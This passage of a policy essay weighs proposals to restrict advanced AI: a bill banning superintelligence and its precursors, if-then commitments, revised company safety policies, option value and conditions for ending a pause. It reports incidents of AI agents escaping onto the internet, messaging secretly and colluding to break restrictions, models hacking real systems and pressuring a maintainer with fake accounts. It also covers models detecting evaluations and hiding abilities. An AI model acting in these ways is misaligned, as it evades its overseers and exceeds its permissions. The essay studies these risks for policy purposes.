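Prosecutors would not have to prove that a violation was intentional, because the criminal penalties also apply to recklessness. In American law, people are usually reckless when they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Including recklessness is sensible because a company could otherwise protect itself by never testing its models for the listed traits. But recklessness about a trait that "could lead to" something else involves two uncertain steps, so a researcher might go to prison for ignoring the risk that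 a model would acquire an ability that might, in some later model, contribute to superintelligence.

Alongside the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced systems, which its sponsors define as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department, which would also review their plans before development and approve each system before public release. The pause covers large models whether or not they have any of the listed traits, so the bill restricts much more than its name suggests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

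### The case for banning precursors

A law that banned only finished superintelligence would be very difficult to enforce. Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But the ban would apply only once such a system existed, and a system that meets the second half of the bill's definition can disempower humanity, so the officials sent to destroy it might well fail.

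The sponsors point to recent failures of control in less capable systems. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own. The agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and a more capable system might need less time than that to put itself beyond human control.

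In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Cappelletti quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who agrees, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Aguirre argues for stopping early because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it. He would also forbid some intrinsically dangerous work, and his list, which resembles the bill's, includes AI that can improve itself autonomously and AI designed to escape confinement.

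This is the lead-time argument again, but the sponsors have written its conclusion into a definition. Nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous, or even close to superintelligence, because the phrase "could lead to" rests on the assumption that the law must act before such evidence exists. In Turner and Hartzell's template, the harm is superintelligence, the remedy is a ban backed by prison, and the required evidence is a mere possibility. A good memory, long-term planning and skill at mathematics could also lead to superintelligence, but they are excluded because they are not on the list of six. If courts or the new department treated the list as examples, the definition would have no clear boundary.

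A precursor rule could in principle have a clearer limit. Suppose researchers could measure capability on a scale where superintelligence begins at 100, and no new model had ever scored more than 15 points above the previous one. Stopping development at 85 would then be enough, and anyone who wanted to stop it at 40 would have to give some other reason. How early the ban applied would depend on the largest plausible jump between one test and the next. No such scale exists. If one did, people who expect sudden breakthroughs would ask for a wider margin, but they would at least have to defend an estimate of how large a breakthrough could be.

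The listed traits also need different justifications. Hacking and weapons design are dangerous whether or not they lead to anything else, and legislators can cite evidence about both. The incidents of 2026, for example, are observable reasons to restrict AI that breaks into computers. Automating research is mostly harmless in itself, so the case for banning it depends almost entirely on what it might lead to. The bill treats all the traits as steps towards superintelligence, which gives the best-supported restrictions the same speculative basis as the others.

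### Whether today's models are already illegal

Del Schlangen argues in Reason (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built. When the sponsors introduced it, they attributed two of the abilities on the list to today's models, which they said "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

Schlangen supports the second claim with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the contributions add up, the pace without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the earlier one, so AI raised it by at least a third. Whether this "greatly" accelerates research is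 debatable, but Schlangen points out that the bill covers systems that *automate* research, without requiring them to do so greatly.

This objection is strong if the bill is meant to ban only superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. The pause may indeed leave some systems alone, but the ban on precursors also covers possessing and deploying finished models. If a general-purpose model can hack, a hospital that uses it to study proteins is deploying a banned system.

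Downloaded models make the problem worse, because anyone with a copy of an open-weight model that can hack would possess a banned system, even if they used it only to write letters. The government might never prosecute them, but a ban on possession gives it a reason to look at what people keep on their own computers, which even MIRI's draft treaty avoids.

The sponsors have a partial answer. Their summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so they evidently expect developers to keep some models after changing them. But the skills needed for AI research are probably as hard to separate from ordinary programming as the skills needed for hacking.

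Schlangen also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. On its own, this objection is too strong, because governments ban the possession of enriched uranium before it has caused any harm. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and they have no comparable way to measure whether an ability "could lead to" superintelligence. This is why Aguirre wants crisp definitions for anything governments prohibit outright. The bill puts grey areas in the category with the harshest penalties.

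The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, responded to the sponsors' announcement before they had introduced the bill (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that a sweeping ban would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic benefits "based largely on predictions about what AI might become", and that safety research should proceed alongside development. He rejects the lead-time argument itself, so no redrafting would satisfy him. His point about benefits is most persuasive against the pause and the precursor rule, which would affect models people already use. A ban on finished superintelligence would also give up possible benefits, but those are as speculative as the dangers.

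Castro adds that a halt in the United States will not make China stop. Aguirre, who wants superintelligence prohibited, writes that developers can generally get around a local ban on a technology by moving, which is a reason to take Castro's point seriously. The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. A ban with a narrow target can therefore need broad supporting measures that the definition of superintelligence doesn't limit.

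### Banning only recursive self-improvement

In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the next Congress and might win some Republican support. Reason reports that he wants the restriction to last "until we have better control on the situation".

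There is a principled reason to single out self-improvement. On the imaginary scale from earlier, a model that scored 85 and could improve itself might pass 100 before anyone tested it again. Preventing self-improvement would keep the jumps between tests small, so regulators could wait longer before restricting anything else. When Scalia asked for a principled difference between health insurance and broccoli, he wanted one connected to the reason for acting. Self-improvement meets that standard because the lead-time argument depends on warning signs coming too late, and rapid self-improvement is one of the main reasons they might.

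The narrower ban would also restrict much less. Other laws could deal with weapons, hacking and deception based on the evidence for each, and human researchers could keep building more capable models, possibly all the way to superintelligence. The ban's narrow scope is therefore a real limit, but anyone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal no matter how people built it will see that limit as a loophole and ask for the rest of the September bill.

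Whether the ban would be better bounded in practice depends on how it defines "recursive self-improvement", and nobody has supplied a definition. When the podcast's interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the phrase once without defining it. If the skinny bill borrowed the wording about automating or greatly accelerating research, it would raise the same dispute over today's models. Banning any use of AI in AI research would be clearer, but it would stop a researcher from using a coding assistant even to fix a typing error.

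Congress could instead limit how much AI may speed up research, but it would need a baseline. If the law forbade a company to double its pace of research within a year, a company that sped up by 50% every year would comply, and after five years it would be working 7.6 times as fast. A fixed baseline, such as the pace of research in 2024, would prevent this. But inspectors would have to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI, and defendants facing prison would contest the estimates.

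A third option is to require people to choose the design of each new model and approve each training run. Inspectors could check this from a company's records, and people with very different views of the risk could agree on whether somebody had signed. But researchers might approve plans they no longer understood because the AI's previous suggestions had worked. To check whether researchers understood what they approved, inspectors would have to watch how they worked, including the code they wrote and the questions they asked their AI tools. Congress could limit these inspections to the few companies able to train the most advanced models, but the law would then depend on a compute threshold as well as a definition.

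## Waiting for evidence while keeping the ability to act

A ban on recursive self-improvement would apply whether or not anyone had seen an AI do something dangerous. Some people who take the danger seriously would rather wait for evidence, and they have proposed two compatible limits on restrictions. Under the first, an *if-then commitment*, a company or government promises to apply a stated restriction if it observes a stated capability or event. Under the second, governments may prepare the means of restricting AI, such as records of who owns AI chips, but not yet use them.

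### Threshold, test and response

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains if-then commitments, and its main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky helped develop these commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might serve as thresholds, or "tripwires". One is the ability to advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%.

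The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody could run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model to find out where novices most need help. Most tests in 2024 only asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may still be unable to guide a novice through the real work.

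If a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even keep the model, which probably means pausing development when the tripwire is near. According to Painter, in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, people often say that the purpose of testing for dangerous abilities is to trigger security requirements like these.

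If-then commitments work well as a limiting principle. They don't restrict a model that lacks the triggering capability. People who expect that capability soon can also accept the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the first group will expect strong safeguards soon and the second will expect to pay for little more than testing. Karnofsky doesn't offer if-then commitments as a limit on all AI policy, since they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

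### What the companies promised and then changed

Three companies had published detailed frameworks of this kind by 2024. OpenAI committed not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with levels of protection, and committed the company to pause if the protection wasn't ready. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but mostly left matching them for later.

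Companies both tightened and loosened their safety commitments in 2025. In May, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. In September, Google DeepMind extended its framework to models that might manipulate people or interfere with attempts to shut them down. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

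The largest retreat came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

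Karnofsky supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic replied in the discussion that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic also argued that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a commitment.

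Karnofsky's 2024 paper supports his claim to consistency, because it suggests an "escape clause" for a company whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every company has such a clause, one careless developer can release all the others from their commitments, and the developers with the weakest protections still determine how fast the rest move. In the same paper, Karnofsky says that voluntary commitments probably won't keep risks low and that regulation will be needed.

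Anthropic's new policy removes restrictions, but it also relies more on publishing risks, stating what safeguards the whole industry would need and inviting outside review. In October 2026 the company gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). These changes make it easier for outsiders to see a danger, but they don't commit anyone to act on what outsiders find.

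Anthropic loosened its restriction on itself as its models improved, although critics of the lead-time argument expect restrictions to escalate. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes to prevent such loosening by holding companies to the triggers that people would plausibly have written in 2020. One such trigger is AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post says that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. That conclusion is hasty, since people in 2020 knew little about these systems and might have written poor triggers. But if companies revise a threshold every time a model approaches it, the threshold doesn't protect the public or show critics where restrictions will stop.

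Some people in the industry now want to slow down without waiting for a particular trigger. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry has "shared safety bars". Until those bars exist, his proposal has no threshold that a sceptic could check.

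### How a test can miss the danger

An if-then commitment works only if somebody notices when its condition has been met. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, because a model that fails a test might succeed with a different prompt, further training or better tools.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, even though it may be behaving normally. A model could also deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

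Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 80% of the time with no false alarms. A model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%, so the test is very useful. If models hid the ability so well that the test caught only 20% of the dangerous ones, a model that passed would still have an 8.2% chance of being dangerous, and the testers would have learned almost nothing from the pass.

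Karnofsky's remedy is a safety buffer, applying the restriction when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4. The buffer is sensible when the response is better security, but it changes the standard of evidence from "the model can do this" to "we can't show the model can't". If the response were a pause, the commitment would start to resemble Manson's catastrophe principle, which requires only that nobody can rule out the harm. Karnofsky acknowledges that people who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably never find the framework cautious enough.

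Some of the difficulty comes from secrecy, which is easier to change than the nature of AI. A METR employee writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, to prepare a public report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies specific questions and show how each related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a full description of how the company trained it. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

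The companies could also redact their answers, so for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When a wider group saw it, they raised many new considerations. The author would prefer the complete openness about research that Plan A requires, but accepts that it would destroy valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. Risks that look unobservable to the public may therefore be partly observable to someone with enough access. This is a good argument for giving inspectors access before restricting the technology.

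### Whether demanding evidence delays action

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that AI policy should rest on a better scientific understanding of the risks. They propose that governments plan which policies they would consider under which conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm. *Transformer* notes that this closely resembles if-then commitments. Such planning would let a government prepare for a danger without assuming that it is real.

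Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for better evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should aim first to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways governments could help people identify and study AI's risks.

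The two positions are close, since Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and research. They differ on what governments should do while evidence is missing. Tobacco companies used demands for proof to stall, but others who demand proof may not be stalling. The tobacco case also differs because researchers could study people who already smoked, whereas there is no comparable group to study for a failed superintelligence project.

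Kapoor and Narayanan called catastrophic misalignment, unlike nuclear war, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and further research might show this. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors reply that forecasts of nuclear war also depend on judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Alexander and his co-authors also argue that uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI were safe.

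The emphasis on producing evidence suggests a principle under which governments could impose only measures that help to produce evidence of a danger, such as incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers, until such evidence exists. This would rule out compute caps and bans, and people could apply it without agreeing on the risk. But it would also allow a government to read everyone's conversations with AI, since that would produce evidence too. The principle therefore has to limit how intrusive the search may be, perhaps by confining it to developers.

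### What people had observed by late 2026

Evidence is less scarce now than when Karnofsky wrote. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

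Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* mentions two other incidents. In one, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Mythos model used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer of a software project. In the other, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

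People disagree about what these incidents mean. Some of the people the post describes think the behaviour is more like addiction than deep misalignment. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and a model trained this way might obsessively pursue success at a task without having any plan against people. One commentator warned against confusing whether a hacker could use such a model with whether the model itself has dangerous aims.

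The incidents are much better evidence on the first question than on the second. They show that models can get into real systems and that developers make mistakes in containing them. The OpenAI agents that went unnoticed for nearly two weeks are further evidence of poor containment. The strong version of the lead-time argument depends on a model hiding a long-term aim of its own until it is strong enough to act on it, and nobody has shown that this has happened. Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment, which is slightly reassuring, though investigators are least likely to find the cases where concealment worked.

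The risk is now partly observed. A government can point to events to justify rules on isolating tests, reporting break-ins and securing dangerous models, and sceptics can examine the same events. The case for a worldwide halt still depends on an inference from reckless behaviour in tests to a successful takeover by a more capable system. That inference has become more plausible, but a government would need to support it separately.

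### The value of being able to act later

The second limit is based on *option value*, the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. This value depends on the chance that a useful warning arrives in time. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander puts the chance of a warning shot before the point of no return at 50%. He defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The point of no return is when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

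He thinks a warning is plausible because current AIs fail in strange, uncoordinated ways. A hostile AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might also act now despite a small chance of success, since waiting would gain it nothing. But people may not trust AI with anything important until it is clever enough to hide its intentions, and companies could dismiss smaller failures as ordinary bugs. Given companies' current safety efforts, he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity.

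Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and that, if it is, warning signs would appear half the time. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units, a restriction that reliably prevented it would mean a loss of 30, and preparing to restrict AI would mean a loss of 1. The sizes of these losses are invented.

| Policy | AI is safe (80%) | Dangerous, with warning (10%) | Dangerous, no warning (10%) | Average cost |
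|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Restrict now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare, and restrict after a warning | 1 | 31 | 101 | 14 |

Preparing is the best policy, even though restricting immediately is worse than doing nothing. Before subtracting the cost of preparation, the option is worth

*p* × *s* × (*L* − *R*) = 0.2 × 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 7,

where *p* is the chance of danger, *s* the chance of a usable warning, *L* the loss and *R* the cost of the restriction. A government should therefore spend up to 7 units on being able to act, and no more.

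This limit holds only if dangers sometimes give warning and the possible loss is not too large, and many advocates of early restrictions reject both conditions. If dangers never give warning, *s* is zero and the option has no value, because the government would never know when to use it. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of 100, restricting now still loses 30 units, while preparing loses 104 on average. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better than restricting now only if the loss is below 260. Option value therefore gives people with moderate views a reason to stop at preparation, but not people who regard the loss as almost unlimited.

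### How governments could lose the ability to restrict AI

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett considers how governments could lose the option to act later. He imagines a future in which major governments have decided to restrain AI, and lists 15 developments that could prevent them from doing so or make it much harder. He also classifies each development by how easily governments could reverse it.

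| How hard it is to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | People defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train models across small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
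| Almost impossible | Algorithms improve; new methods need much less computing; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |

Many of these problems make others worse. For example, untracked chips matter more when algorithms improve. A finished model is hard to get rid of because training normally creates many copies, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

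Barnett recommends that governments act now on chips and information. He wants them to find existing chips, prevent smuggling, and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. He also wants them to pay for better monitoring technology, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and share some information with rival countries. He says this would cost relatively little and would not halt AI. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's head, made the same point to Canadian parliamentarians, saying that building an off-switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to openparliament.ca.

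Kapoor and Narayanan also want to prepare for surprises, but they call their goal resilience and reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. They worry that a system with few suppliers has single points of failure. The AI Futures Project replies that governments can respond faster when they have fewer organisations to deal with. After a terrorist attack, for example, a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because concentration preserves the option to restrict AI but makes it harder to carry on if a supplier fails or abuses its position. A government that keeps the chip industry concentrated is favouring the option to restrict, so the policy is less neutral than the phrase "preserving optionality" suggests.

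### Carlsmith on building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for "capability restraint", which includes both slowing AI development and building the ability to slow it in case evidence later shows that this is necessary. He says that opponents who admit that survival might require restraint, but refuse to consider it, are in effect planning "to die" if it does.

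He thinks the danger justifies only a limited delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He expects safety research to reduce the risk that quickly for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. He criticises advocates who would restrain AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly delay reduces it.

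Carlsmith also argues that countries might not need to force each other to slow down. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You may want to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to wait even without a treaty. Each country then needs to be confident that the other is holding back, which makes monitoring more valuable. The reasoning fails if one government thinks the risk is negligible, because it would rush whatever the other did.

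He takes the dangers of restraint seriously. A national regulator can approve or reject AI models without building any, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this, and inspectors who examined the safety of an American model might pass its secrets to China. Countries may therefore be tempted to merge their projects or let one power dominate, and either would concentrate control. He thinks that monitoring thorough enough to rule out secret research on algorithms would be "extremely scary", much scarier than monitoring chips.

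For these reasons, Carlsmith accepts that governments might one day be right to reject every available form of restraint even though a significant risk of misalignment remains. Few advocates of restraint say this so clearly, and it answers the critics' complaint that the argument would justify restraint in all circumstances. But he gives no rule for deciding when the drawbacks are too great, so others can't apply this limit themselves. People who disagree about the probabilities would reach that point at very different times.

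### Whether keeping the option is already a restriction

Some preparations restrict very little. Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project argue for "basic common-sense steps" against dangers that may be decades away. They agree with Kapoor and Narayanan on transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. Most of these measures impose little burden, and a legislature could repeal the domestic rules fairly easily if the danger never appeared.

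Barnett's proposals go further. He would have governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing power in large data centres instead. This would immediately disadvantage a university that wanted its own chips, and it would have to trust the data centre with its work. New chips would also work only if their location could be securely verified. Preserving the option to restrict AI in this way therefore requires some monitoring and some limits on what people can buy, though both apply to chips and their owners, and the monitoring need not reveal what anyone asks an AI.

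The larger problem is that these measures mostly protect against developments that Barnett considers reversible or merely difficult to reverse. Tracking chips would not stop algorithms from improving or a company from training a dangerous model, which are the changes he considers almost impossible to undo. He writes that regulation that permits the development or release of any catastrophically dangerous AI "may fail to preserve the option of future restraint". His definition of such an AI includes one that people could modify to help substantially in developing another dangerous system.

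On this view, governments would eventually have to prevent some models from being trained in order to remain able to prevent others. The definition covers almost as much as the "could lead to" clause in the Sanders and Casar bill. A government that wants preparation to keep limiting its restrictions has to accept that some events could end its ability to act while it waits. Barnett would not accept this for the most dangerous models, and neither would anyone who thinks that a single such model could be fatal.

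A promise to build the capacity and use it only if necessary is also too vague. As Alexander observes in *Introducing Plan A*, everyone who obstructs a technology thinks their own case is justified, so the maxim "don't do it unless it's justified" restrains no one. The condition for using the capacity needs to be one that somebody else can check. For example, a law could let officials collect the locations of chips now, but forbid them to disable any until an independent body had confirmed a specified event, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control. The hardware design would matter too, because if a chip stops working whenever it fails to prove its location, whoever controls the proof can already disable it.

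## Conditions for ending a restriction

A legislature that decides when officials may start restricting AI also has to decide when they must stop. How long a restriction lasts can matter as much as what it covers. In the invented cost-benefit example, a thirty-year halt cost $3 trillion, or $100 billion a year if spread evenly. At that rate, a two-year halt would cost $200 billion, half as much as licensing, even though it forbids far more while it lasts.

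A temporary restriction needs an end condition that somebody could observe. If the dangers of AI give no warning, nobody can tell from years without an incident whether a pause is still needed. A pause that lasts "until it is safe" could then continue indefinitely, unless the rule names some other observation that would end it.

### Who decides, and what happens if they disagree

The main proposals end in very different ways.

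| Restriction | Condition and evidence | Who decides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | At least six months pass | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse to pause | Each laboratory resumes when it likes, unless a government stops it |
| 2025 statement | Scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, and the public supports it | Nobody specified | The ban continues |
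| MIRI's draft treaty | Researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, and governments meet several other conditions | The United States and China, each with a veto | The halt continues while both stay in the treaty |
| Plan A | A ceiling on capability rises in stages, guided by published research and safety checks, and reaches superintelligence in 2040 | The participating governments, weighted by bargaining power | They bargain, and either power can disable the other's chips |
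| Sanders-Casar pause | A new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | The department, once Congress has funded it | The pause continues |

Only the 2023 letter ties the end of a restriction to elapsed time, and its six months was a minimum. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They did not say how long it should last.

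It is harder to tell whether a consensus exists than whether a date has passed. The 2025 statement's signatories want "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", but they don't say who would decide whether either exists. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. The other 62% put the chance lower. If consensus means that three fifths of researchers put the chance below 10%, it already existed two years before the statement. But if it means that nine tenths put it below 1%, a small group of pessimists could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Public support is easier to measure but may have little to do with safety, since voters might reject a safe system that threatened their jobs or accept a dangerous one they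 expected to make them rich.

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions. Besides the record of solved problems, they would require agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before ending the halt. If governments had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the first four conditions within thirty years, they would have a 41% chance of meeting all four. Adding the other three at the same odds would lower that to 21%. Unemployment is also a poor reason to prolong a halt that governments justified by the risk of extinction. Ball predicted that a national regulator would come under pressure over such concerns.

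The halt would make the required record difficult to build. Researchers could still study existing models, but the treaty would forbid the more capable ones on which they expect alignment to become hard. Suppose they somehow aligned 20 successive generations of models without a failure. As a rule of thumb, *n* successes and no failures show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 15%. This bound is still above the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. A good theory of why the methods worked would allow a more confident conclusion, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues also want agreement about the methods.

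This supports the critics' objection that nobody can ever meet an open-ended condition. Scher and colleagues reply that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that leaders could shorten it if they later thought this acceptable. Their reply assumes that leaders would be free to follow the evidence. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's survey of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, quotes Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause. She expected the question of when to lift it to become a culture-war issue "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would need a police state, but Alexander points out that California has effectively banned building houses without becoming a police state.

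Plan A raises the ceiling in steps instead of relying on a single decision about safety. At each step, researchers can check whether methods that worked on one system also work on a slightly stronger one. The weakness is that the last step, to superintelligence, is the one where a failure would be irreversible. If safety research had not succeeded by 2040, governments might have to choose between keeping a deal that was becoming harder to enforce and allowing a system they did not trust.

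The condition for ending the Sanders-Casar pause is the most observable, because anyone can check whether a department has staff and has issued rules. But neither fact shows that AI is safe. An administration that wanted the pause over could meet the condition within months by hiring quickly and adopting the companies' own policies as rules. A Congress that disliked the department could refuse to fund it and so prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally. The board of AI experts described in Sanders and Casar's summary would only advise.

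Alexander calls this design a "regulatory pause". He thinks an overcautious regulator would be depressing if AI's worst effect were more spam, but might be acceptable to someone who fears that AI will destroy the world. It would not satisfy people who think a superintelligent AI could trick the regulator into approving it.

The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end condition, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes it as permanent. This is stricter than the 2025 statement, under which scientists and the public could eventually permit superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. His position is more moderate, but it would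 be no easier to tell when people have "much better ideas" than when they have reached a consensus.

Since governments often fail to agree, the default outcome may matter more than the condition itself. Sanders introduced another bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until "such legislation expressly terminates the moratorium". Even a comprehensive safety law would therefore leave the moratorium in force unless it expressly ended it. A president who vetoed such a law could keep the moratorium in force with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. The wait could be long, since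 Cappelletti reports that Congress has struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules.

### What a safety case can show

A government could lift a restriction for any developer with a good enough *safety case*, without waiting for a general consensus. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator makes the argument, and a regulator checks it for flaws.

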